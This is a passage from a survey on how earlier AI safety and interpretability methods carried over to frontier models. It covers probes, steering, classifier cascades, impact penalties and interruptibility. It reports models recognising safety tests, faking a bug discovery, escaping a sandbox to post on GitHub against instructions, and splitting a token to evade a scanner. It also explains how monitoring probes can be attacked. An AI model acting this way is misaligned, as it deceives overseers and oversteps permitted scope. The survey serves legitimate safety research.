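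The lens can show only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two words, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. Some computations also don't use these directions at all. When Gurnee's group replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named a French author if asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Independent support is modest so far, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

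### Use before a release

Gurnee's group applied the lens to a test in which Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations. The model then mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7 per cent.

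The model therefore got a perfect score in the original test partly because it recognised that it was being tested, which matters to anyone who uses such scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. This recognition was far from the only reason for the score, since the altered model still refused in 167 runs. Removing directions also puts a model into a state that ordinary use may never produce, so 7 per cent isn't an estimate of how often it would attempt blackmail in reality.

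Other cases came from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a program, inserted a fake one, and presented it as a discovery. The lens listed "fake" before any word about deception appeared in the model's text. This is evidence of the second grade, a production test. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers applied the lens to these cases before the model came out, or that a lens result delayed or changed a release. The researchers recommend the lens for flagging transcripts for review, but decline to claim it would be sufficient for monitoring.

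### Where the methods came from

Judging from this history, later research may have kept the question behind feature visualization and the gradient mathematics behind saliency maps, but not the optimized pictures or the heat maps. The papers' own accounts of their origins support this guess better for feature visualization than for saliency maps.

There is a clear line from feature visualization to autoencoders. *Zoom In* (2020) cites *Feature Visualization* (2017) for its polysemantic unit and introduces superposition to explain such units, and autoencoders were a response to superposition. Olah worked on both papers and then at Anthropic, which published the autoencoders. The pictures didn't carry over to language models, but the older practice of looking at strongly activating examples did. *Zoom In* describes that practice as a classic method from visual neuroscience, so it isn't distinctive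 of feature visualization.

In their account of attribution patching's origins, Kramár and colleagues trace activation patching to causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding how a cause produces its effect. They also note that researchers had used similar gradient formulas to prune unimportant parts of networks, but they don't mention saliency maps. Nanda presents the attribution patching formula simply as a linear approximation to activation patching. Some influence from saliency maps is plausible, because Grad-CAM had already applied gradients to internal units and Olah knew the attribution literature well, but the similar mathematics could also have come from elsewhere.

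Gurnee and colleagues place their Jacobian lens in a tradition of treating networks as locally linear, and they include gradient-based attribution in its history. They also name closer relatives, especially the logit lens, which applies a model's output step directly to its middle layers. Saliency mathematics is therefore a documented precursor of the Jacobian lens, though not a central one. The lens uses this mathematics for the goal of feature visualization, which is to find what an internal state means across many inputs.

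| | Saliency maps | Feature visualization |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Altered: researchers now mostly ask which internal parts mattered, instead of which pixels | Altered: the unit of study is now a direction in activation space instead of one neuron |
| Method | Altered: gradients of internal activations, with a production test at Anthropic but only partial evidence of descent. No public evidence that frontier developers rely on input heat maps | Replaced: strongly activating text and written descriptions took over from optimized inputs |
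| Finding | Carried over: gradients miss effects where a response has levelled off, and readable explanations can come from untrained networks | Carried over: many single neurons respond to unrelated things |
| Evaluation practice | Unchanged for image models. Tests of autoencoders against random networks closely resemble it, but their descent from it is unconfirmed | Partly carried over: researchers still check interpretations against real examples, a practice older than feature visualization |

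## Linear probes and concept vectors

To build a linear probe, researchers choose a property, such as whether a text asks for help with a cyberattack, and train a simple classifier to detect it in a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a list of features, and researchers then have to work out what each one means.

### From activations to a decision

To build a probe, a researcher collects texts or images labelled 1 if they have the property and 0 if they don't. She runs each one through the network and records the activations $h$ at some layer. The probe computes

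$$p=\sigma(w^\top h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the network's own weights. For example, if a layer has two activations and the trained probe has $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=-1$, a text with activations $(1.5, 0.5)$ scores 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 82 per cent. A text with activations $(0.5, 1)$ scores −1, or 27 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the probe flags only the first text.

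Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared linear probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without affecting what they measure. They trained probes throughout ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, to predict each image's label. The error fell from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent at the last block, and almost never rose from one probe to the next.

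Linear probes can classify images more accurately from later layers because training rearranges the information until a flat boundary can separate the labels. The later layers contain no new information about the image, since each is computed from earlier ones. Alain and Bengio compare this to a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

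According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), two other groups had already trained classifiers on word representations in 2015 to find out which properties of words the representations encoded.

### Concept activation vectors

The weights $w$ of a probe also define a direction in activation space. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used this to test whether a classifier's answers depend on a concept people care about. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations for, say, striped objects from those for random photographs. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

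If $z$ is the classifier's score for "zebra", its sensitivity to stripes on one image is

$$S=\nabla_h z\cdot v$$

With a gradient of $(0.5, -0.2)$ and $v=(0.8, 0.6)$, $S$ is 0.28, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive. Even a random set of images yields a vector, so the group typically repeated the training 500 times with different random photographs and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5.

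TCAV showed that stripes mattered for classifying zebras and red for classifying fire engines. Two widely used classifiers also linked "apron" to women, although nobody had trained them on gender. In another test, the group trained networks on photographs with captions printed in them, then removed the captions to see whether each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps for some of the same networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 per cent of the time.

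### Present, readable or used

A successful probe can support three different claims. For example, a language model might read "The keys to the cabinet" and have to choose between "is" and "are".

- The information is present if some function of the activations, however complicated, can recover that the subject is plural.
- It is linearly readable if a linear probe can recover it.
- The model uses it if changing it would change the model's choice of verb.

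The first claim is weak, because activations that preserve the whole text contain everything anyone could work out from it. A linear probe tests the second claim directly but provides little evidence about the third. TCAV comes closer to testing the third, since its gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in the activations.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, tested the third claim on a small language model. They trained probes to read whether the verb should be singular or plural, then used the probes to adjust the model's internal state after it had read the subject. The model then chose the right verb form much more often. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property from the activations and checked whether the model's predictions got worse. They did not always get worse, even when a probe could read the property accurately.

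A probe that monitors for cyberattack requests is useful whether or not the model relies on the direction the probe uses, as long as the probe works on new requests. But if the model doesn't rely on that direction, an attacker may in principle be able to change the probe's output without changing the model's answer.

### Control tasks

A probe might also learn the task on its own instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a measure of this called selectivity. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can only solve this task by memorising each word's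 tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real task may therefore reflect a greater capacity to memorise. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second was more selective by 5.4 points.

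*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need controls but disputed the control task. The task gives "love" a single tag, although in real text the word can be a noun or a verb. The best solution is therefore pure memorisation, and the task hardly resembles language. The paper proposed an alternative measure, which Belinkov reports is almost equivalent to the original.

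Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It assigns random labels by position in the model's reasoning instead of by word.

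### Anthropic's cascade

Developers became interested in probes largely because they cost little to run. Screening every conversation with a separate language model is expensive. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, adds about 25 per cent to the cost of running Sonnet. A probe instead reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Anthropic on requests about biological weapons. The linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the main model's size, and added almost no computation. They also worked as a first stage that passed suspicious prompts to a stronger classifier. But the people who wrote the test attacks were targeting other systems and didn't know about the probes, and the researchers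 warned that probes might do worse against a direct attack.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, supplied that test for a complete system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works as a cascade:

1. A linear probe reads Sonnet's activations and scores every exchange as the model writes.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange.
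3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's, and refuses if the total is too high.

Suppose the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, where higher scores are more suspicious. Their weighted average is −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the conversation continues. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. Averaging also helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

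Anthropic ran the system on production traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a system normally makes decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so at most 0.05 per cent of traffic was flagged wrongly.

The cascade needed about one-fortieth as much computing as Anthropic's baseline, an exchange classifier that reads every prompt and reply in full. Only part of this saving comes from the probe, because an earlier cascade of two ordinary classifiers, with other improvements, had already cut computing by a factor of 5.4. The version with the probe cut it by a further factor of about eight. Its flag rate was well below the 0.38 per cent Anthropic had published for its original system, but the exchange classifier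 and the earlier cascade did slightly better, at 0.038 and 0.036 per cent.

Human red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None found a single strategy that got answers to all eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They found one "high-risk" vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five. At the rate for Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers, the same number of attempts would have produced about four. The result is encouraging, but one vulnerability is too few to establish how much safer the new system is.

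### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because they can closely resemble ordinary security work. To save computing, they trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of other lengths too, including very long ones.

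| | Plain linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The plain probe averages its score over all tokens, so a long prompt dilutes the signal. If ten consecutive harmful tokens score +4 each and 9,990 harmless ones score −2, the average is −1.99. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which here would be +4. It also passes the activations through a small neural network first, so it is not linear.

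A simpler fix kept the probe linear and used the peak of a running average. It detected 98 per cent of the long attacks but also flagged 14 per cent of harmless long prompts. Anthropic's linear probe also uses a running average, but its training gives extra weight to the tokens that look most harmful, and the subject it detects is probably easier to distinguish from everyday requests.

Google also tried a cascade in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judged only the cases where the probe was unsure. The cascade had a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A cascade also makes the probe a new target for attackers, because the stronger classifier never examines a request that the probe passes as harmless.

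The paper states that its findings informed misuse probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini, which counts as stated use, the highest grade of evidence. The evidence for Anthropic is slightly less clear. Its paper says that the cascade "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5", but this could refer only to the experiment. The shadow deployment is at least a production test.

### Steering

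A direction found in the activations can also serve to change a model's behaviour. In activation steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations while the model writes:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Researchers often find the direction by averaging the activations for each of two opposite kinds of text, such as angry and calm replies, and subtracting one average from the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the behaviours that researchers have linked to such directions. Steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and leaves the weights unchanged, but, as the title suggests, it is unreliable.

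Steering and TCAV are closely related mathematically. TCAV calculates how the output would respond to a tiny step along $v$, while steering takes a large step in the same direction. If a score initially rises by 0.28 per unit, a step of 5 units should add 1.4, provided the network stays close to linear over that distance.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) instead traces the idea to image generators, in which researchers could add a smile to a face by moving along a direction, and names the Plug-and-Play Language Model as an early antecedent. Kim's group had also cited related work on image generators, so the two lines of research may share an origin, but whether steering descends from concept activation vectors is unconfirmed. *Representation Engineering* (2023) treats reading a concept and controlling it as two parts of one programme, much as Giulianelli's group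 had combined them in 2018.

In an experiment with Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers intervened in the same general way by removing directions for words such as "fictional", but this doesn't show that Anthropic steers the models it sells.

### Is a probe too generic to count?

One could object that a linear probe is just logistic regression, which statisticians used long before AI safety was a field. Counting every use of it as transfer would mean counting every use of other standard statistical methods, such as averaging. Alain and Bengio also wanted to understand and debug image classifiers, not to prevent their misuse.

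The first part of the objection fails if the test is what the original paper added. Alain and Bengio's contribution was to fit separate classifiers to the intermediate layers of a trained network without altering it. A logistic regression on the words of a prompt would not count, because it doesn't use those layers. Both companies use Alain and Bengio's method and cite the 2016 paper for linear probes.

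Linear probes and concept vectors began as interpretability research, and developers later gave them a new purpose. Kim's group came closest to that purpose before 2020. In an appendix, it found that adversarial images labelled "zebra" had unusual TCAV scores. It suggested that comparing an image's scores with the usual ones could raise an alert, but doubted that this would be enough for a defence.

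### What carried over from probing

Researchers first used probes to find out what a network represents and where, and they still study that question. Developers now deploy probes for a different purpose, detecting misuse.

Probing carried over to production models. Anthropic's probe is still linear, though it uses activations from all layers at once and is trained with a modified loss. Google's best probes are also separate classifiers trained on the model's activations, but they are nonlinear. The evidence that concept activation vectors carried over is weaker, since neither company's account describes TCAV scores as part of its safeguards.

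The finding that training makes useful categories linearly readable holds at least partly for language models. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, Anthropic's linear probe almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. But Google found that a direction learned from short prompts can fail on long ones.

Academic researchers still use control tasks. Anthropic and Google instead report missed attacks and false alarms for their monitors, which makes sense for a safeguard. A developer can tolerate a probe that memorises as long as it catches attacks it hasn't seen, and selectivity doesn't measure whether it does.

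## Side effects, safe exploration and interruption in small environments

An agent can do damage even while carrying out an ordinary request. Before 2020, researchers studied this danger with simulated agents in small environments. The 2016 agenda of Amodei's group included side effects and unsafe exploration, and researchers also worried that an agent might learn to resist being stopped. Language models that operate computers now run into all of these problems, but few of the older methods have carried over.

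### A box in the way

In one of the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues built in 2017, a box blocks an agent's way to a goal cell. The agent can push the box but can't pull it. On the short route, it pushes the box into a corner, where the box stays permanently. On a longer route, it pushes the box sideways and could still push it back later.

Suppose the routes take five and seven steps. With 50 points for the goal and a loss of one point per step, the agent earns 45 on the short route and 43 on the long one. The hidden score subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner, so the short route scores 35 and the long one still scores 43. An agent that receives only the reward will take the short route, because the reward doesn't depend on the box.

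Leike's group called this a specification problem, because the reward omits something that matters, and classed safe exploration as a robustness problem, where the reward is correct. They tested two standard learning algorithms, which collected the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden scores of the specification problems, as expected, since neither had a way to handle those problems.

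### Penalties for impact

Krakovna, one of the gridworld researchers, and her colleagues proposed a general penalty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It charges the agent for states that it can no longer reach, whatever objects they involve. In the notation of *Low impact agency* (2023), slightly simplified, the penalty averages over all states $x$:

$$d(s,b)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(0,\;R(b,x)-R(s,x)\big)$$

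Here $s$ is the state after the agent's action, and $b$ is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step. $R(b,x)$ is the reachability of $x$ from $b$, which in the simplest version is the probability of ever reaching $x$ under the best policy.

An example room has two rows of three cells. A robot starts at the top left, its goal is at the top right, and a vase stands in the cell between them. The vase breaks if the robot enters that cell. The robot can be in five cells while the vase is whole and in six once it is broken, so the room has 11 states.

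- While the vase is whole, the robot can still reach all 11 states.
- After breaking it, the robot can reach only six. The penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45.
- With the gridworld rewards, the direct route earns 48 and the detour 46. If the designer multiplies the penalty by 10, the direct route is worth only 43.5, so the robot goes round.

The designer never has to mention the vase, but does have to choose the multiplier. Below 4.4, the robot would still break it.

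Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP) in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It looks at how well the agent could still pursue other goals. The designer supplies auxiliary rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most that the agent could earn under $R_i$ in the long run after taking action $a$. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the agent's adjusted reward as

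$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

where $a_0$ means doing nothing. Suppose one auxiliary reward is for dusting the vase and another for visiting a corner, and each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Breaking the vase reduces the first to 0 and leaves the second at 10, so the fraction is 0.5. A $\lambda$ above 4 then outweighs the two steps saved. The auxiliary rewards needn't concern vases at all. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), even randomly generated ones made gridworld agents cautious but still effective.

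Relative reachability charges only for losses, whereas AUP also charges for gains, such as picking up a master key that the task doesn't require.

Both penalties need a baseline, and Leike's group had already identified a problem with using inaction. An agent penalized for differences from a world in which it was never switched on has a reason to undo its own work. For example, a robot rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids this, because leaving the vase alone once it is safe incurs no penalty.

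### Limits during learning

In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam and colleagues set a limit on harm instead of a price. The agent maximises its expected reward $J_R$ while keeping an expected cost $J_C$, such as the number of collisions, within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

At each update, the algorithm looks for the best policy that is close to the current one and has a predicted cost within the limit. Small updates keep the predictions fairly reliable, so the agent should stay close to the limit throughout training.

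Suppose a fast route earns 10 points with 0.3 expected collisions, and a slow one earns 8 with 0.05. If each collision carries a 5-point penalty, the fast route scores higher, at 8.5 to 7.75. If expected collisions are instead limited to 0.1, the agent can't always take the fast route, but it can take it one time in five, which brings the average to exactly 0.1. The limit still permits some collisions, so it suits minor damage such as scraped paint better than fatal accidents. Research on safe reinforcement learning still draws on this work, and *SGPC* (2026) cites it along with several successors.

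### Stopping an agent

Another gridworld has a corridor where the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being frozen until the episode ends, still losing a point per step. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. If the direct route takes 7 steps and the route past the button takes 13, then over a 100-step episode the agent averages −28.5 on the direct route and 37 if it presses the button. Ordinary training therefore teaches it to disable the interruption.

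Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for learning algorithms that would neither prevent nor seek interruptions. Roughly, an agent using such an algorithm ends up with the policy it would have learned without interruptions.

Suppose a robot's best next move is worth 10, but half the time an operator overrides it with a move worth 2. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates a situation's value from the best move available, so its estimate stays at 10. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, learns from the moves that are taken, including the operator's, so its estimate falls to 6. If another route is worth 8, the Sarsa agent will start avoiding the place where it gets interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs only a simple change to become so.

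The proof has limited use for language models. Leike's group lists policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use for reinforcement learning on language models, among those that need modification to be safely interruptible. Users also mostly interrupt a model when nobody is updating its weights, so any resistance must come from earlier training. Anthropic's blackmail scenario, in which a model learns that an executive plans to shut it down, tests for such resistance by observing the model's behaviour.

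### Scope failures in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, so the effect, like that of pushing the box into the corner, couldn't be undone.

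In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions, and a scanner blocked it after detecting a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running. OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these.

In September, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, gives two main reasons. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and it had trouble with "scope authorization", meaning it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also named scope as a shortcoming in remarks quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model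 release over safety concerns*.

OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra completed unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have suspected that it was in a simulation. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

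Safe exploration has also become a practical problem. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes how an agent got through a gap in network restrictions during a training run and OpenAI then stopped the run.

### What developers do instead

Many assistants block forbidden actions and ask the user to confirm sensitive ones. OpenAI found that this wasn't enough for long tasks, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence does not. It added a monitor that reviews the entire sequence and can pause the session until the user has checked it. It also turned the incidents into tests and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour. They missed a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to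 kill, but the command timed out before running.

OpenAI describes using isolation, network controls and wider monitoring during training. Developers also train models on written rules, such as the Model Spec and Claude's constitution. Unlike a gridworld agent, a language model can be told in words to avoid a side effect such as breaking a vase.

Developers also use the KL penalty in RLHF, which resembles the older impact penalties but measures how unusual an output is for the starting model. An agent can therefore delete a folder with an ordinary command and incur little penalty. Ziegler's group took the KL penalty from work on music and dialogue, so its use isn't evidence that impact penalties transferred. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it may fail to control advanced agents when the starting model merely predicts what a trusted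 person would do.

### Adaptations by other researchers

Overman and Bayati rebuilt AUP for language-model agents, replacing the $Q$-values with scores from weaker models. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. About half the time, they told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. They used ten calls to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to score each patch for anything suspicious. The penalty was the total difference between these scores and those for the least thorough patch, which stood in for doing nothing.

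Instead of fixing $\lambda$, they adjusted it after every choice:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_t+0.3\,(\ell_t-\alpha)\}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the chosen patch contained a planted vulnerability and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate. With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent, a bad patch raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a safe one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe patches therefore offset one bad patch, which keeps the long-run rate near one in twenty.

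The penalty reduced the measured rate from 55.0 to 5.0 per cent. But the share of problems solved also fell, from 29.0 to 14.3 per cent, barely above the 12.0 per cent from always choosing the least thorough patch. The method also needs someone to find out whether each chosen patch was bad, which was easy here because the researchers had planted the vulnerabilities.

Constraints have also been used to train language models. Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University published in 2023, trains one model on people's judgements of helpfulness and another on their judgements of harm, then maximises helpfulness within a limit on harm. It enforces the limit with an adjustable penalty weight instead of Achiam's update rule.

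*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a measure close to the gridworlds' hidden score. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each specifies which changes the user has authorised. A program compares the agent's changes with the authorised ones. For example, if a user asks for a reply to a customer, the agent is allowed to send the reply but not to comment on a linked internal ticket.

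Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs. The paper also reports such changes in 12.8 per cent of successful runs, but this figure includes ambiguous requests, where the model has no goal it could fail to meet and any change it makes before asking a clarifying question is a violation. On the other tasks, the figure was 4.1 per cent. Authorisation is also different from impact, since an email can't be unsent even if the user asked for it, while an unauthorised comment may be easy to delete.

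### Missing states or missing effort?

One explanation for the lack of reuse is that the older formulas need a small state space, which language agents don't have. Relative reachability averages over every state. The room with the vase has 11 states, but a computer with 300 files, each present or deleted, has $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. AUP needs the best possible return for every auxiliary reward, which nobody can compute for an agent that browses the web.

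Researchers may also have put too little effort into adapting the methods. *Task Success Is Not Enough* works with a small, well-defined part of the state. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) treats the state as hidden and estimates from text how much an agent can influence it, an idea related to a 2016 suggestion by Amodei's group. Files are also easier to restore than vases if there is a backup.

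The formulas couldn't be reused as written because the state space was missing, and substitutes may have taken so long because of a lack of effort. But better impact penalties might not have prevented the failures of 2026. Impact penalties were meant to cover things that people forget to mention, whereas OpenAI had explicitly told its model to post only to Slack. A reachability penalty would also have missed the attempt to get private solutions, since copying a file destroys nothing. AUP might have caught it, because the solutions would have increased what the agent could achieve.

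### What carried over from the small worlds

The problems carried over to frontier language models. Side effects and accidents during training have the highest grade of evidence, because OpenAI describes working on both. The side-effect problem has changed, because developers now also have to deal with agents that go beyond what they were explicitly permitted to do.

AUP and constrained optimisation carried over in altered form, but the only evidence for this comes from outside application. OpenAI's July account of its safeguards does not mention AUP, constrained optimisation, relative reachability or safely interruptible algorithms, though this omission is only weak evidence about other developers.

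The finding that an agent can succeed at its task while causing unwanted side effects carried over, as did the trade-off between caution and usefulness. An impact penalty that is too large stops a robot from doing anything, and according to Digital Trends, Jain thinks it is still hard to keep an agent within scope while letting it push through obstacles. The guarantee for Q-learning did not carry over to policy-gradient training.

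Researchers are again scoring side effects separately from task success, and before release OpenAI tests whether models stay within scope. Both practices resemble the gridworlds' hidden scores, but it is unconfirmed whether they derive from them. Researchers also still use the gridworlds, and Overman and Bayati used one to compare their method with the original AUP.

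## What distinguished the ideas that were reused

Developers say they use learning from comparisons, adversarial training, adaptive testing and activation probes. For certified defences, out-of-distribution detection and impact penalties, the only public evidence of use comes from outside researchers. There are at least six plausible explanations for this difference, but each fits at least one case badly.

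### Better products

A company that sells models has limited engineering time, so it will favour research that improves them in ways customers notice. Learning from comparisons did this, since labellers preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 with more than 100 times as many weights. Impact penalties can instead make a model less useful. The version that Overman and Bayati built for language models halved the share of software problems solved.

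Frontier developers now work in several countries, and Adam Gleave, head of the research organisation FAR.AI, argues in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that everyone is only as safe as the least safe model. He therefore thinks safety researchers should aim for techniques good enough to give a company a competitive advantage.

Anthropic's cascade of probe and classifier is hard to explain by usefulness, because users gain nothing directly from having their requests screened, and the cascade blocks some harmless requests. Such safeguards probably let a company sell a model it would otherwise hold back, but counting that as usefulness stretches the term to cover nearly anything a company decides to do. Protection against threats is better treated as a separate explanation.

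### Methods that grow with computation

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that researchers favor expert knowledge because they plan over short periods. The available computation looks fixed over a single project, so expert knowledge is the quickest way to improve, but far more computation becomes available over a slightly longer period.

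If he is right, safety methods that learn what matters should outlast methods that need designers to specify it. Learning from comparisons replaced a handwritten reward with a learned one, and larger reward models were more reliable under optimisation. The certified defence against word substitutions, by contrast, needed a list of permitted synonyms.

Adversarial training fits this pattern less well, because it scaled badly on images and Google and OpenAI still adopted it. Both now use a language model as the attacker, which should improve as models do. That explains why the new version might last, but not why anyone adapted the old one.

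### Problems that scale does not fix

Sutton's argument is about methods. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested across dozens of models whether the problem itself goes away as models improve. The title refers to presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety.

They first gave 26 chat models a capability score, a weighted combination of twelve ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the combination along which the models differ most. This one score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

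$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. The formula assumes no ties. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 80 per cent. The group reversed scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For vision models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

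| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, quality of conversation as judged by a model | 78.7% |
| ANLI, questions written to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| Jailbreaks with optimised suffixes | −28.4% |
| Projected gradient descent on ImageNet | −41.8% |
| Calibration error, language models | 20.1% |
| Brier score, language models | 95.5% |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% |

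For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent, and the group counted anything below 40 per cent as low. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability.

The two calibration measures show how much the choice of metric matters. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus the average of $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the chance of being right, and lower scores are better. A model that is 70 per cent confident and right 70 per cent of the time scores 0.21, while one that is 95 per cent confident and right 95 per cent of the time scores 0.0475. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because it is more accurate.

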